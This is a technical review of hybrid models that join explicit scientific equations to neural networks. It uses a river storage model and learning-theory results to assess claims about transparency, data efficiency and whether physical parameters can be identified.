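# Hybrid models that join an explicit domain model to a learned predictor: evidence on transparency and data efficiency

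## How the two parts are joined, and what is claimed for them

A hybrid model is a prediction system that joins a domain model to a learned component. The domain model is an explicit set of equations or rules, written by people, that describes how part of the world works. The learned component, usually a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees, is fitted to data. Chemical engineers began to build such systems in the early 1990s, often calling them grey-box models. Hydrologists, climate scientists, biologists, maintenance engineers and computer scientists who combine neural networks with logic have since taken up the idea. *Integrating Scientific Knowledge with Machine Learning for Engineering and Environmental Systems* (Willard, Jia and colleagues, 2020) reports two publications under the term "physics-informed ML" for 2017 and 63 for 2020. According to this survey, the usual motive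 for combining the two parts is that explicit models of nature are approximations with parameters estimated from limited observations, while purely learned models need more labelled data than most scientific fields have and can give physically impossible answers.

### A river as a store of water

Rivers make a convenient example, because a usable model of one can be very small. It treats the whole catchment (the land that drains to one point on the river) as a single store of water:

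dS/dt = P − E − Q

Here S is the water in the store, P is rain, E is evaporation, including what plants give off, and Q is the outflow in the river. Water that comes in and does not leave stays in the store. A second equation relates the outflow to the storage, in the simplest case Q = S/k, where k is a number of days. Suppose the catchment holds 100 mm of water, spread evenly over its area, and k is 20. The river then carries off 5 mm a day. If 12 mm of rain falls and 3 mm evaporates that day, the store gains 4 mm, and the next day's outflow is 104/20, or 5.2 mm.

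All of that is explicit, and a person could do it on paper. But S is a latent variable, a quantity inside the domain model that the data do not contain. In *Assessing the simple dynamical systems approach in a Mediterranean context*, Adamovic, Braud and colleagues (2015) point out that a gauge can measure a river's flow directly, while nothing measures the storage of a whole catchment. They applied a model of this kind, which the hydrologist James Kirchner had proposed in 2009, to four catchments in the Ardèche in southern France.

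The results also suggest where a learned component might help. The model did well in wet periods and poorly in summer, when evaporation is high and the team had only a rough formula for it. In one catchment, the records gave 1,633 mm of rain a year and 1,579 mm of river flow, which leaves 54 mm for evaporation, when about 700 mm was expected. That gap probably came from errors in the rainfall figures rather than from the storage equation. A network could therefore learn the evaporation, the relation between storage and outflow, a correction for bad rainfall data, or whatever the equations get wrong.

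### Five couplings

In the formulas below, x stands for the weather record up to the day in question and N for a neural network.

Feature coupling runs the domain model first and gives its latent variables or predictions to the network as extra inputs:

predicted flow = N(x, S, S/k)

The network produces the final number. *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, a 2020 paper on lake temperatures, describes the hoped-for behaviour, in which the network keeps the physical model's output where it is good and corrects it elsewhere. In *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026), a short simulation of a planetary system produces the elements of each orbit, which the learned part takes as input.

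Parameter coupling reverses the flow. The network sets the domain model's parameters, and the domain model produces the prediction:

k = N(x), then predicted flow = S/k

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, built river models this way. Their network is an LSTM, which keeps a running memory and so suits time series. It takes in rain, temperature and potential evaporation, along with 22 fixed characteristics of the catchment, and outputs new parameters for each day. In the smallest version, the parameters are k, which ranges from 1 to 500, and a factor from 0 to 1.5 that scales evaporation. The network can affect the modelled river only through these two numbers, so the model conserves water whatever values the network outputs.

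In residual coupling the network adds a correction. *Physics-Guided Deep Learning for Dynamical Systems* (2021) writes the prediction as a plain sum of a physical part and a learned part, which for the river gives:

predicted flow = S/k + N(x)

The correction can also go inside the storage equation:

dS/dt = P − E − Q + N(x, S)

*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) uses this second form, a universal differential equation, for models of the brain. A correction to the output does not change S, but a correction inside the equation accumulates in it. A spurious millimetre added today drains out of the store over the following weeks, so S is no longer a record of rain minus losses. *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning* (2024) corrects the output for roughly this reason, since its designers want the physical model to still be of some use by itself.

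Penalty coupling puts the domain model into the training objective and nowhere else. The network predicts both storage and flow, and training minimises a weighted sum:

α × (error against measured flow) + (1 − α) × (violation of the storage equation)

The violation is the squared difference between dS/dt and P − E − Q, calculated from the network's own predictions and averaged over days. *Residuals Are Not Enough* (2025) gives the objective in this form. The equation has no influence when α is 1 and gains influence as α falls. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, explain that building a law into a model's design removes functions from the set it can represent, while a penalty leaves that set unchanged and steers training towards some of the functions in it. The penalty is therefore a soft constraint, and the network's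 predictions for a new day can still violate the water balance.

Simulation pretraining, finally, uses the domain model as a source of practice data:

train N on weather and simulated flow, then train N further on weather and measured flow

A modeller can simulate a thousand years of river flow in an afternoon, including floods that no gauge has recorded, and train a network on the results. *A Comprehensive Review of Digital Twin* (2022) lists this method among ways to reduce the amount of real data a learner needs. After training, the network predicts without the simulator, so users can inspect the storage S only if the modeller trained the network to output it too.

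Working systems often mix these. The lake model mentioned above, for instance, combines physical constraints in the training objective with training on simulated output.

### Fixed or joint, before or after

Two further choices cut across the five couplings, and they turn out to matter as much as the coupling itself.

Hybrid models differ in whether the domain model is already fixed when learning starts. *Physics-Guided Deep Learning for Dynamical Systems* distinguishes two-stage training from joint training. In two-stage training, the modeller first fits the equations alone to the data, here by choosing the parameter k, and then trains the network on the remaining error. Joint training adjusts k and the network's weights together to minimise the error of the combined prediction.

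Joint training usually has more room to reduce that error. But if the network can compensate for a bad k, the combined error is the same with a good k or a bad one, so training does not push k towards the right value, and the fitted value may be a poor guide to how fast the catchment drains. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* gives a related warning that unconstrained learned corrections can absorb several distinct modelling errors at once. Fixing the domain model first avoids some of this, but its mistakes then become permanent and affect everything it passes to the network.

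The other choice is the order of the parts. The domain model's guarantees hold for the final output in parameter coupling, where the domain model comes last, but not in feature coupling, where the network comes last. Most neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logical rules, also put the explicit part last. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a meadow as waterlogged or dry, and a written rule issues a flood warning if the meadow is waterlogged and the forecast is for more than 30 mm of rain. The rule is clear, but the label it uses may be wrong. If the training data contain the correct warnings but no correct labels, the network may learn a wrong meaning of "waterlogged" that still produces the right warnings (known in that field as a reasoning shortcut).

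Hybrid mechanistic modeling and neurosymbolic AI developed separately but have much the same structure. Samadi and Schuppert (2026), in *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI*, translate the common hybrid designs into neurosymbolic terms. In their translation, the equations take the place of the rules, and the learned component supplies degrees of belief about the unknown quantities.

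### The claims, in 1992 and in 2026

One of the founding papers makes both of the claims usually made for hybrids, transparency and data efficiency. In *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, Psichogios and Ungar (1992) modelled a fed-batch bioreactor, a tank of growing cells that receives nutrients during the run. Balance equations track the contents of the tank, much as the storage equation tracks water. The equations lack a dependable formula for quantities that no instrument measures, such as the cells' growth rate, so a neural network estimated these, which makes the model an example of parameter coupling. Psichogios and Ungar reported that the hybrid predicted far better than a standard black-box network, both within the range of its training conditions and outside it. They also found that it was "easier to analyze and interpret" and could learn from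 "significantly fewer" examples.

In 2026, Samadi and Schuppert write that a hybrid "inherits" three properties from its mechanistic part: interpretability, data efficiency and the ability to extrapolate. The 1992 claims were narrower and rested on a comparison on one process. The 2026 paper makes its claim about hybrids in general, in the introduction, and cites earlier work for it. Its own experiments are about how to measure a hybrid's uncertainty. The claim seems too broad, because a network pretrained on simulations also derives from a domain model but may contain no interpretable quantity.

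Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024), in *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies*, credit serial designs, where one part feeds the other, with needing less data, extrapolating better and improving understanding. They mostly expect parallel designs, which add a learned correction to a complete physical model, to be more accurate within the range of the training data.

Schweidtmann and colleagues also illustrate the saving in data with a small example. A system has three inputs, each of which can be set high or low, so finding every main effect and interaction takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 experiments. If the third input is already known to enter only as a factor x₃/(x₃ + p), the learned component has two inputs left to deal with, and four experiments are enough. This holds only if p is known as well, since a function of two such inputs already has four unknown coefficients and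 p would be a fifth. The factor also has to be correct, and they acknowledge that an error in the built-in knowledge biases the model and limits how good it can get.

### What "transparent" could mean

Transparency is harder to define than data efficiency, partly because the word covers several things. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) distinguish it from interpretability. For example, a lender could give each refused applicant the true reason for the refusal and still keep the full decision rule secret. Writers on hybrid models tend to use the two words interchangeably, and what they mean by them can be divided into three testable questions.

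A person can follow the river model's calculation when the model is used alone. In the parameter-coupled version, a person can follow the calculation from k onwards, but k itself comes from an LSTM with 64 hidden values, which nobody can follow by reading it. Zhong and colleagues require a faithful explanation to reveal the reasoning the model actually used. "The flow is high because the store is full" meets that standard only if the full store raised the flow. If the network raised it by lowering k, the explanation is false. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether they can use the parts they can follow.

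A latent variable is faithful if its value matches the real quantity its name refers to. Zhong and colleagues use the word differently, to describe explanations that are true to the model. Good predictions do not show that a latent variable is faithful. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, 2026) makes this point for biology, where many different models may reproduce the same data equally well. In the river model, a flow of 5 mm a day can come from 100 mm of storage with k at 20 or from 200 mm with k at 40, so a network that is free to change k every day can get the flow right with the wrong amount of water in the store.

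Comparison with measurements not used in training does help. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the soil moisture inside their model with ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past conditions at the land surface. This is a good test of its kind, but it has two limits. ERA5-Land is itself partly model output. The team also rescaled its values to run from 0 to 1 and judged the match by correlation, so the comparison covers the timing and shape of changes in soil moisture, but not the amount of water.

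A latent variable helps explain the final prediction only if the prediction depends on it in a way a person can understand. The formula S/k meets this condition because, with k held constant, twice the storage gives twice the flow. The formula N(x, S, S/k) doesn't show how the prediction depends on S. The network's output might not depend on S at all, might depend on it in one season and not in another, or might even fall as the store fills up. This can be tested by changing S while holding the other inputs constant and observing the prediction. A feature-coupled model could contain a perfectly accurate soil moisture value and still fail this test.

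### Learning curves and the need for a good opponent

A claim that a model needs less data is a claim about its learning curve, which plots its error on new cases against the number of training examples. For example, a researcher might train a model on one, two, four and eight years of river records, each time measuring its error on years kept out of training. Data efficiency is the horizontal distance between two such curves, or the difference in how much data two models need to reach the same error. If a hybrid needs two years of records to reach an error that a pure learner (a model of comparable capacity, trained on the same data without the domain model) reaches after six, the domain model has reduced the data needed by four years of records.

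A comparison at one sample size cannot show that a hybrid is more data-efficient. If the hybrid is more accurate when both models are trained on all the data, that shows a gain in accuracy, but not how many more examples the pure learner would need to match it. The two models' learning curves may also cross. Correct equations help most when examples are scarce, but wrong equations can keep the hybrid's error above the level the pure learner reaches with enough data.

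The gap between the hybrid's learning curve and the pure learner's also depends on how carefully the pure learner was tuned. A large network with settings chosen for plentiful data will do badly on one year of records because it fits the noise. A smaller network, or one with stronger regularisation (restraints in training that favour simpler functions), might do far better on the same year. The domain model in a hybrid acts as a similar restraint, whether or not its equations are true. A hybrid can therefore appear to save data when compared with a poorly tuned learner, even if any sensible restraint would have saved as much. In a fair comparison, both models have the same inputs and receive the same tuning effort, and both are retuned at every sample size.

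Before comparing anything with their LSTM, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues trained it on two published benchmarks, scored so that 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. Its median score was 0.87 on British rivers, against the published 0.88, and 0.74 on American rivers, against 0.759. They attribute these small gaps to the published figures coming from several networks averaged together. The results show that the LSTM is a competent baseline for large data sets, but not that it is one for small data sets, where the best settings may be quite different.

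How much data a hybrid needs also depends on how k was chosen. If k came from fitting the equations to twenty years of flow from the same river, a hybrid said to need only two years of data has still benefited from twenty.

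## What learning theory says about saving data

Correct knowledge reduces the data a learner needs by ruling out wrong answers in advance. Wrong knowledge can rule out the true answer, and more data may not correct the mistake. Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between variance, the error that comes from having a small, noisy sample, and bias, the error that would remain even with endless data.

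### A guess and an average

Suppose a hydrologist wants the mean flow of a stream in June. The true value is 5 mm a day and a domain model gives 5.5, so the model's error b is 0.5. The hydrologist has n independent measurements, which scatter around the true mean with a standard deviation σ of 2.

The domain model's squared error is b² = 0.25 for any n. The average of the n measurements has an expected squared error of σ²/n, or 4/n, which is 1 for four measurements and 0.25 for sixteen. The average therefore has a lower expected squared error than the domain model only when there are more than sixteen measurements.

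Combining them does better than either. If the hydrologist puts weight w on the domain model and 1 − w on the data, the expected squared error is

w²b² + (1 − w)²σ²/n

The first term is squared bias and the second is variance. The best weight is (σ²/n)/(b² + σ²/n), which falls as measurements accumulate.

| Measurements | Data alone | Best weighted average | Best weight on the model | Weight kept at 0.8 |
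|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.0100 | 0.0096 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

With the best weight, the combined estimate is exactly as accurate as a plain average of n + σ²/b² measurements, here n + 16. The domain model therefore replaces 16 measurements whether the hydrologist has 4 or 400. As n grows, the two learning curves stay 16 measurements apart horizontally, but the vertical gap between them shrinks to almost nothing. If the domain model's guess had an error of 0.05 instead of 0.5, it would replace 1,600 measurements.

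The last column uses the weight that was best for four measurements, whatever the number of measurements. Beyond 24 measurements, keeping that weight is worse than ignoring the domain model, and at 400 the squared error is about sixteen times that of the data alone. More measurements barely reduce the error, because the term w²b² contributes 0.16 and doesn't depend on n.

The best weight depends on b, which the hydrologist doesn't know. The average of four measurements has a standard error of 1, twice the domain model's mistake, so the hydrologist can't detect the mistake. With 400 measurements, the standard error is 0.1 and the mistake is obvious, but by then the domain model adds little.

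The same balance appears in networks trained with penalty coupling. *Effective Dimensionality as an Operator Invariant for Physics-Preserving Constraint Adaptation* (2026) derives an optimal penalty weight, at which the reduction in variance balances the bias from a wrong equation. *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?* (2026) gives an example of the floor, though it varies the noise rather than the number of observations. The error in a fitted coefficient shrank in proportion to the noise when the differential equation was correct. When one rate in the equation was wrong, the coefficient was off by 29.8% with noisy data and 29.7% with noise-free data, and changing the network's architecture did not reduce the error.

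### Counting what an equation leaves open

Most learners have to find a whole function rather than one number, so the saving depends on how much of the function the equation does not determine. Marcondes (2025), in *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method*, works this out for learners with a fixed number of coefficients. One of his examples is the heat equation, which describes how temperature spreads along a rod. A polynomial of degree at most p in each of position and time has (p + 1)² coefficients, but only p + 1 remain free if the polynomial must satisfy the heat equation. With p = 9, that leaves 10 unknowns instead of 100.

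If q is the number of coefficients and q₀ the number left free, the bound on squared error falls from order q/n to order q₀/n. In the heat example, the learner reaches the same bound with a tenth of the data. The river model from the previous section is more extreme, because if k, the rainfall and the evaporation are all correct, the only unknown left in the storage equation is the amount of water in the store on the first day.

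The theorem requires a linear equation, independent examples, noise with limited variance and a sample large compared with q. Under those conditions, a penalty whose weight is above a certain threshold gives as good an error bound as building the equation into the learner. Marcondes compares upper bounds, so the true errors would show the same saving only if those bounds are of the right order.

If the equation is wrong, the penalty helps only while the true function's squared violation of it, minus the smallest violation the learner could achieve, stays below a threshold of order 1/n. This resembles the comparison of b² with σ²/n in the stream example. For any fixed mistake in the equation, the benefit in the bound eventually disappears as data accumulate. The penalty weight must also shrink towards zero, at a rate that depends on the size of the mistake, which nobody has measured.

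### Rates for penalty coupling

Polynomials of fixed degree are a small class of functions. A flexible learner has no fixed number of coefficients, so theorists restrict the smoothness of the true function instead. They assume that it has s derivatives of limited size, which places it in what mathematicians call a Sobolev space, and write d for the number of inputs. Knowing only this, the best guarantee that any method can give is a squared error that shrinks in proportion to

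n^(−2s/(2s + d))

At the Sobolev rate, squared error falls faster with more data when the function being learned is smoother, and more slowly when it has more inputs. For one input and one derivative, the error falls as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of data points, so cutting it tenfold takes about 32 times as much data. The squared error in estimating a single mean falls as 1/n, so the same cut takes ten times as much.

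Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*, asked when an equation improves on the Sobolev rate. Their learner chooses the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖² + μ‖D(f)‖²

The first term is the training error and the third is the violation of the equation, as in the penalty objective for the river. D(f) is what remains when f is substituted into the equation. The second term, which is new, penalises roughness by adding up the squared size of f and its derivatives. Without it, the method can fail even for very simple equations. The weights λ and μ set how much roughness and violation count, respectively.

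They proved that for linear equations the minimiser is a kernel estimator, a weighted sum of similarity functions centred on the training examples, whose shape depends on the equation. Existing theory on error rates can therefore be used. The assumptions are independent examples, s greater than d/2, a true function with s derivatives, and noise without very heavy tails.

Their first result is that if λ and μ shrink on a prescribed schedule, the error falls at least as fast as the Sobolev rate, up to logarithmic factors, even if the equation is wrong. A wrong equation can still raise the error at any given sample size.

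The faster rate comes from a deliberately simple case with one input, one derivative and the equation df/dx = 0, which holds only for constant functions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on squared error is

‖D(f*)‖ × n^(−2/3) + n^(−1)

where f* is the true function. If f* is constant, the first term disappears and the learner has the 1/n rate of someone estimating a mean, which is in effect what it is doing. If f* is nearly constant, the slow rate returns but with a small multiplier.

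Doumèche and colleagues checked this on simulated data with 10 to 10,000 examples. The squared error fell roughly as n^(−1.02) when the true function was constant, and as n^(−0.77) when it was 1 + 0.1|x|, which slightly violates the equation. Both rates agree with the theorem. But the simulation compares a correct equation with a slightly wrong one under the same method. They report no curve for a learner without the equation, so the simulation doesn't measure data efficiency in the sense used here.

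### Records in which each day depends on the last

A river record violates the assumption of independent examples, because today's flow depends on yesterday's. The older method cuts the record into blocks far enough apart to count as independent, which reduces the effective sample size. *Physics-informed learning under mixing* (Scampicchio, Toso and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that avoids this loss. For a record of T time steps, the bound has the same two parts: a Sobolev term multiplied by a power of the equation's violation, and a term of order 1/T. Dependence between steps affects only how long the record must be before the bound applies.

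The theorem's conditions are strict. The influence of the system's past must fade over time, the true function must lie in the class that the learner searches, and that function's smoothness s must be at least 2d. The equation must also be linear and elliptic, a type that includes the equations for steady heat flow and steady groundwater flow. The theorem doesn't cover an equation that the true function satisfies exactly, because the required penalty weight grows without limit as the violation approaches zero.

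They also trained a small neural network to predict the motion of a simulated one-wheeled robot, with and without a penalty for sideways slipping. Averaged over 20 sets of training data, the error fell as T^(−1.086) with the penalty and as T^(−0.681) without it. This comparison does include a pure learner, but it illustrates the theorem rather than testing it, because with three or more inputs the theorem requires functions with at least six derivatives, and the network's functions have kinks and so lack even a second.

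### A small mistake in the equation

The bounds of 2024 and 2025 suggest that a slightly wrong equation helps at every sample size, since a small violation multiplies the slow term by a small number. Doumèche (2026), in *Minimax Rates for imperfect Physics-Informed Regression*, shows that this is not true in general. Let r be the order of the highest derivative in the equation and δ the size of the violation. Once δ exceeds a threshold proportional to

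n^(−(s − r)/(2s + d))

the equation can improve on the Sobolev rate by at most a constant factor. If s is greater than r, the threshold shrinks as n grows, so any fixed mistake eventually exceeds it.

The reason is that n examples can't reveal very fine ripples in the true function. As n grows, the undetected ripples become finer, and because the function is smooth, their derivatives of order r become smaller too. An equation that holds only to within δ can't rule out these ripples once they violate it by less than δ.

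The earlier results still hold because they concern the special case s = r, where the exponent is zero and the threshold does not change. Doumèche and colleagues used one derivative and a first-order equation, and Scampicchio and colleagues assumed an elliptic equation of order s. The case s = r is narrow because it assumes no more smoothness than the equation needs to make sense.

The steady water pressure in a uniform aquifer, seen from above, is an example with d = 2. It satisfies a second-order elliptic equation, so r = 2. If s = 3, the best rate without the equation is n^(−0.75). Doumèche proves that exact physics turns the problem into one with d − 1 inputs, which improves the rate to n^(−0.857). If the constants in the two rates were equal, 1,000 measurements with the equation would give the same accuracy as about 2,700 without it, and 10,000 would give the same accuracy as about 37,000.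 Real constants will differ, so these figures only indicate how the saving grows.

The threshold in this example is proportional to n^(−1/8), so it halves only when the data grow 256-fold. A mistake small enough to be harmless at 100 measurements may therefore still be harmless at several thousand. The theorem describes what happens with enough data, and a field with few measurements may never have that much.

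The equation reduces the number of inputs only from d to d − 1 because it doesn't fix the values along the aquifer's boundary, which are an unknown function of d − 1 variables. Assuming boundary values would reduce the problem further, but they can be wrong, just as the equation can. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) therefore defines modelling error as the violation of the equations plus the mismatch with the assumed boundary and starting values.

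The exact-physics rate is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 bound, which approaches 1/T as the violation vanishes. With two or more inputs, Doumèche's lower bound for exact elliptic equations shrinks more slowly than 1/T. The settings differ, however. The lower bound is for independent examples spread evenly over a region with a flat side, and Doumèche notes that the 2025 result has extra conditions on regularisation and sample size. The slower rate is safer for planning how much data to collect.

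Doumèche's lower bounds hold for every possible method, including neural networks, and the threshold also applies to some nonlinear equations. The matching upper bounds cover only kernel estimators with linear, constant-coefficient equations that are elliptic or hyperbolic (hyperbolic equations describe waves and transport). Nearly correct hyperbolic equations often help less than nearly correct elliptic ones.

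He also partly solves the hydrologist's problem of not knowing b. The learner can choose λ and μ by their error on held-out examples, without knowing δ, but this weakens the guarantee by a constant factor plus a very small extra term. With only a handful of measurements, losing that constant factor may cancel the whole gain.

### How often training checks the equation

The objective above penalises the violation everywhere in the region. Real software checks it at a finite number of points. Brogat-Motte, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods*, published in September 2026, separated the n measurements of the function from the m points that carry information about its derivatives. They found two regimes. In squared error, leaving out constants and logarithms:

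with few derivative points: n^(−1/2) × m^(−(1 − β)/4)

with many: n^(−1/(1 + a))

Both a and β lie between 0 and 1. The exponent a describes the complexity of the part of the function that the equation doesn't determine, and β describes how hard it is to learn the rest from derivative points. In the first regime, more points of either kind reduce the error. In the second, only more measurements of the function itself improve the rate. The second regime begins when m reaches about n^(2(1 − a)/((1 + a)(1 − β))).

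That can be a very large number. If the derivative information is the full gradient, a is zero and the second regime has the fast rate 1/n. But with two inputs and s = 3, the change comes at m = n⁴, which for 100 measurements is a hundred million points, ignoring constants. In simulations with these settings, the error did fall and then level off as m grew, but it levelled off at similar values of m for different n, contrary to the formula. Brogat-Motte and colleagues attribute such differences to the unknown constants.

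Extra points take only computing time if the equation is already available, but they cost money if an instrument or an expensive calculation has to supply the derivatives, as with the forces between atoms.

The theorem assumes that the equation is linear with constant coefficients, the data are bounded, the true function belongs to the kernel's class, and the derivative information is correct on average. A wrong equation violates the last assumption, and Brogat-Motte and colleagues list wrong and nonlinear equations among the open questions.

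### From kernels to networks and feature coupling

These guarantees are weaker for neural networks than for kernel estimators. Doumèche's limits on what an equation can achieve apply to networks, but his proofs that a learner attains the saving do not. Marcondes's theorem covers a network only if training adjusts the output layer alone. The kernel results also concern the exact minimum of the objective, and training a physics-informed network sometimes fails to get near it.

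Feature coupling needs a different argument because it involves no penalty. In the river example, it could save data by reducing the number of weights to estimate. With k at 20 days, one day's net rain adds a twentieth of its volume to the next day's flow. That contribution then falls by 5% a day, so less than 1% of it is left after 100 days. A linear learner that predicts flow from the last 100 days of rain has to estimate 100 weights, but it needs only one if it is given the storage S.

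But a feature-coupled network usually receives the rain record as well as S, so it has at least as much capacity as before, and a theorem that counts unknowns does not predict any saving in data. Any saving depends on whether training favours the simple relationship with S over the complicated one with the rain. The pure learner may also do better than its 100 separate weights suggest, since a penalty that keeps neighbouring days' weights similar would already remove much of the difficulty.

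Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, analyse a stricter design. Their predictor uses a wear equation to estimate how worn a machine is, and a simple function converts that estimate into remaining life. The raw sensor readings affect the prediction only through the estimated wear. If the wear equation is of the right type, the number of run-to-failure records needed falls in proportion to the learner's complexity. For a jet-engine benchmark, they estimate a complexity of 320 for an LSTM and 23 for the hybrid, a 93% reduction.

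The same calculation gives a linear pure learner a complexity of 22, and the hybrid saves no data compared with it. The 93% saving therefore measures the difference between a large learner and a small one. The wear equation matters because it may let the small learner predict well, which a linear model trained on raw readings might not do. The figures are also rough, since the 320 is a loose estimate for a network with about 5,000 weights, and the main error bound was on average five times the errors that other researchers had published.

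Le and Nguyen also calculate the error that a wrong wear equation leaves, however many bearings the engineers run to failure. For bearings that last 15,760 seconds on average and whose wear grows as the cube of time, assuming straight-line wear leaves a typical error of about 4,300 seconds. An exponential curve is also wrong, but it is flexible enough to leave only about 500 seconds. With six bearings, the size of the real data set, their formulas predict smaller errors for even the wrong equations than for an unrestricted network, just as the guess of 5.5 mm was better than four measurements.

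The error floor exists because the final function receives only the wear estimate, even when that estimate is wrong. A network that also receives the raw readings can learn to ignore the estimate, so with enough data a bad domain model need not cause permanent error. But because the network can ignore the estimate, it is no longer guaranteed to need less data, and only measured learning curves can show whether it does.

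## When the data cannot fix what a latent variable means

The error rates in the previous section measure only predictions. The named quantities inside a hybrid can stay undetermined even with perfect predictions and unlimited data. A parameter is identifiable if the data permit only one value for it, and a latent variable is identifiable if the data permit only one meaning for it.

### A correction that fits with any slope

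Take residual coupling in its simplest form, where the domain model is a straight line through the origin:

y = θx + g(x)

Here θ is a physical constant that someone wants to know, and g is a network that can represent any function. Suppose the truth is y = 2x + x³, and the measurements have no noise and cover every x from −1 to 1. Then θ = 2 with g(x) = x³ fits exactly, but so do θ = 7 with g(x) = x³ − 5x and θ = 0 with g(x) = 2x + x³, where the domain model contributes nothing. All three make the same predictions over this range, so no test of accuracy within it can distinguish them.

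O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, points out that for any domain model and any value of θ, adding some correction to the model makes the total match reality perfectly. Unlimited observations would therefore reveal the true curve within the range of the data, but not θ. This is harmless if the only aim is to predict within that range, but it matters if anyone wants to interpret θ as a physical quantity or rely on the domain model where there are no data.

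### Choosing the smallest correction

One remedy is to use the network only for what the domain model can't explain. *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (Yin, Le Guen and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called APHYNITY. Among the pairs of θ and g that fit, it looks for the one with the smallest g, measured by its average squared value over the training data. The paper's domain models are differential equations, so g corrects a rate of change. Training simulates the system forward with the current θ and g, compares the result with the observed path, and minimises the size of g plus λ times the mismatch. The weight λ rises during training, which pushes the fit towards being exact.

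Yin and colleagues proved that a smallest correction exists if every function has at least one nearest member in the family of domain models, and that it is unique if every function has exactly one. Straight lines through the origin meet both conditions, so the method would settle on a single θ in the example above. By the same theorem, this θ gives the line nearest to the truth.

The nearest line need not have the true slope. With x spread evenly over [−1, 1], the average of x² is 1/3 and the average of x⁴ is 1/5, so the slope that leaves the smallest correction is

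θ = average of x(2x + x³) ÷ average of x² = 2 + (1/5)/(1/3) = 2.6

At the true slope of 2, the correction is x³, with an average square of 0.143. At 2.6, it is x³ − 0.6x, with an average square of only 0.023. A straight line can fit much of a cubic, and the method includes all of that part in the linear term. The estimate of θ also changes with the range of x, though a physical constant shouldn't. The smallest correction gives θ = 4.4 when x runs from −2 to 2, and 2.15 when it runs from −0.5 to 0.5.

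The method does find the true slope when the missing term is uncorrelated with the known one. If the truth were 2x + x², the smallest correction would give exactly 2, because x² is as large for negative x as for positive x and a line through the origin can't approximate it. One of the cases Yin and colleagues simulated, a pendulum whose domain model lacks friction, nearly meets this condition. Gravity's pull depends on the angle and friction on the speed, and over a full swing without damping the two are uncorrelated. This probably helps explain why their estimates came fairly close to the true values. They present the theorem as a guarantee of "recovering the proper physical parameters", but it guarantees only that there is one answer.

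Richter and Kilbertus (2026), in *OrthoReg*, give a short derivation that makes the limitation plainer. Suppose training minimises the squared error in the rates of change plus λ times the squared size of g. For any given θ, the best g is the domain model's error shrunk by a factor of 1 + λ. Substituting it back leaves

λ/(1 + λ) × (squared error of the domain model alone)

The θ that minimises this is the same as the ordinary least-squares estimate without the network. In the cubic example, the penalised hybrid and a straight line fitted to the data therefore both give 2.6. In practice, APHYNITY can differ from a plain fit of the domain model because it fits whole paths, where errors from a missing friction term build up from step to step.

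Richter and Kilbertus mainly study domain models that training assembles from a library of candidate terms, using a penalty that favours few and small coefficients. That penalty shrinks the coefficients, and the network fills part of the gap. Suppose the true function is the sum of two uncorrelated library terms, each with coefficient 1 and average square 1. With a penalty of 0.2 on the coefficients and λ = 1, their formula gives each term a coefficient of 0.8, and the network relearns 0.1 of each. The equations would mislead a reader even though the library contains both true terms. To remedy this, they penalise any correlation between the network's output and the library terms. This separates the two parts cleanly, but in the cubic example the correction x³ − 0.6x already has no correlation with x, so if the library contains only x, the clean separation is again the one with a slope of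 2.6.

### What statisticians call model discrepancy

Statisticians had this problem well before the current wave of hybrids. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, wanted to fit the unknown inputs of a simulator and at the same time correct its predictions for its own inadequacy. Their model, in the notation O'Hagan uses, is

observation = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

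where η is the simulator and δ is the model discrepancy, the gap between the simulator and reality. This is residual coupling with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, in place of the network.

O'Hagan's main example is an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator computes the work as βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. The true β is 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). The table gives his estimates of β when the fit ignores this discrepancy, with standard deviations in brackets.

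| Measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

In the middle column, the true value is about three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than six with 91. O'Hagan comments that with more data "we become more sure of these wrong values".

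Adding a Gaussian process centred on zero makes the estimate of β much less certain, and more data no longer make the estimate worse, but it still misses the true value. Predictions within the range of the data become accurate and improve with more measurements, but a prediction at x = 6 from data that stop at x = 4 doesn't improve.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied this machine and concluded that only a realistic prior for the discrepancy recovers the true parameter. The prior specifies, before anyone sees the data, which discrepancies are plausible. An engineer would know that friction reduces the machine's output very little at very low effort and more as effort rises. O'Hagan expresses this by requiring the discrepancy δ and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and the slope to be negative at 0.5 and 1.5.

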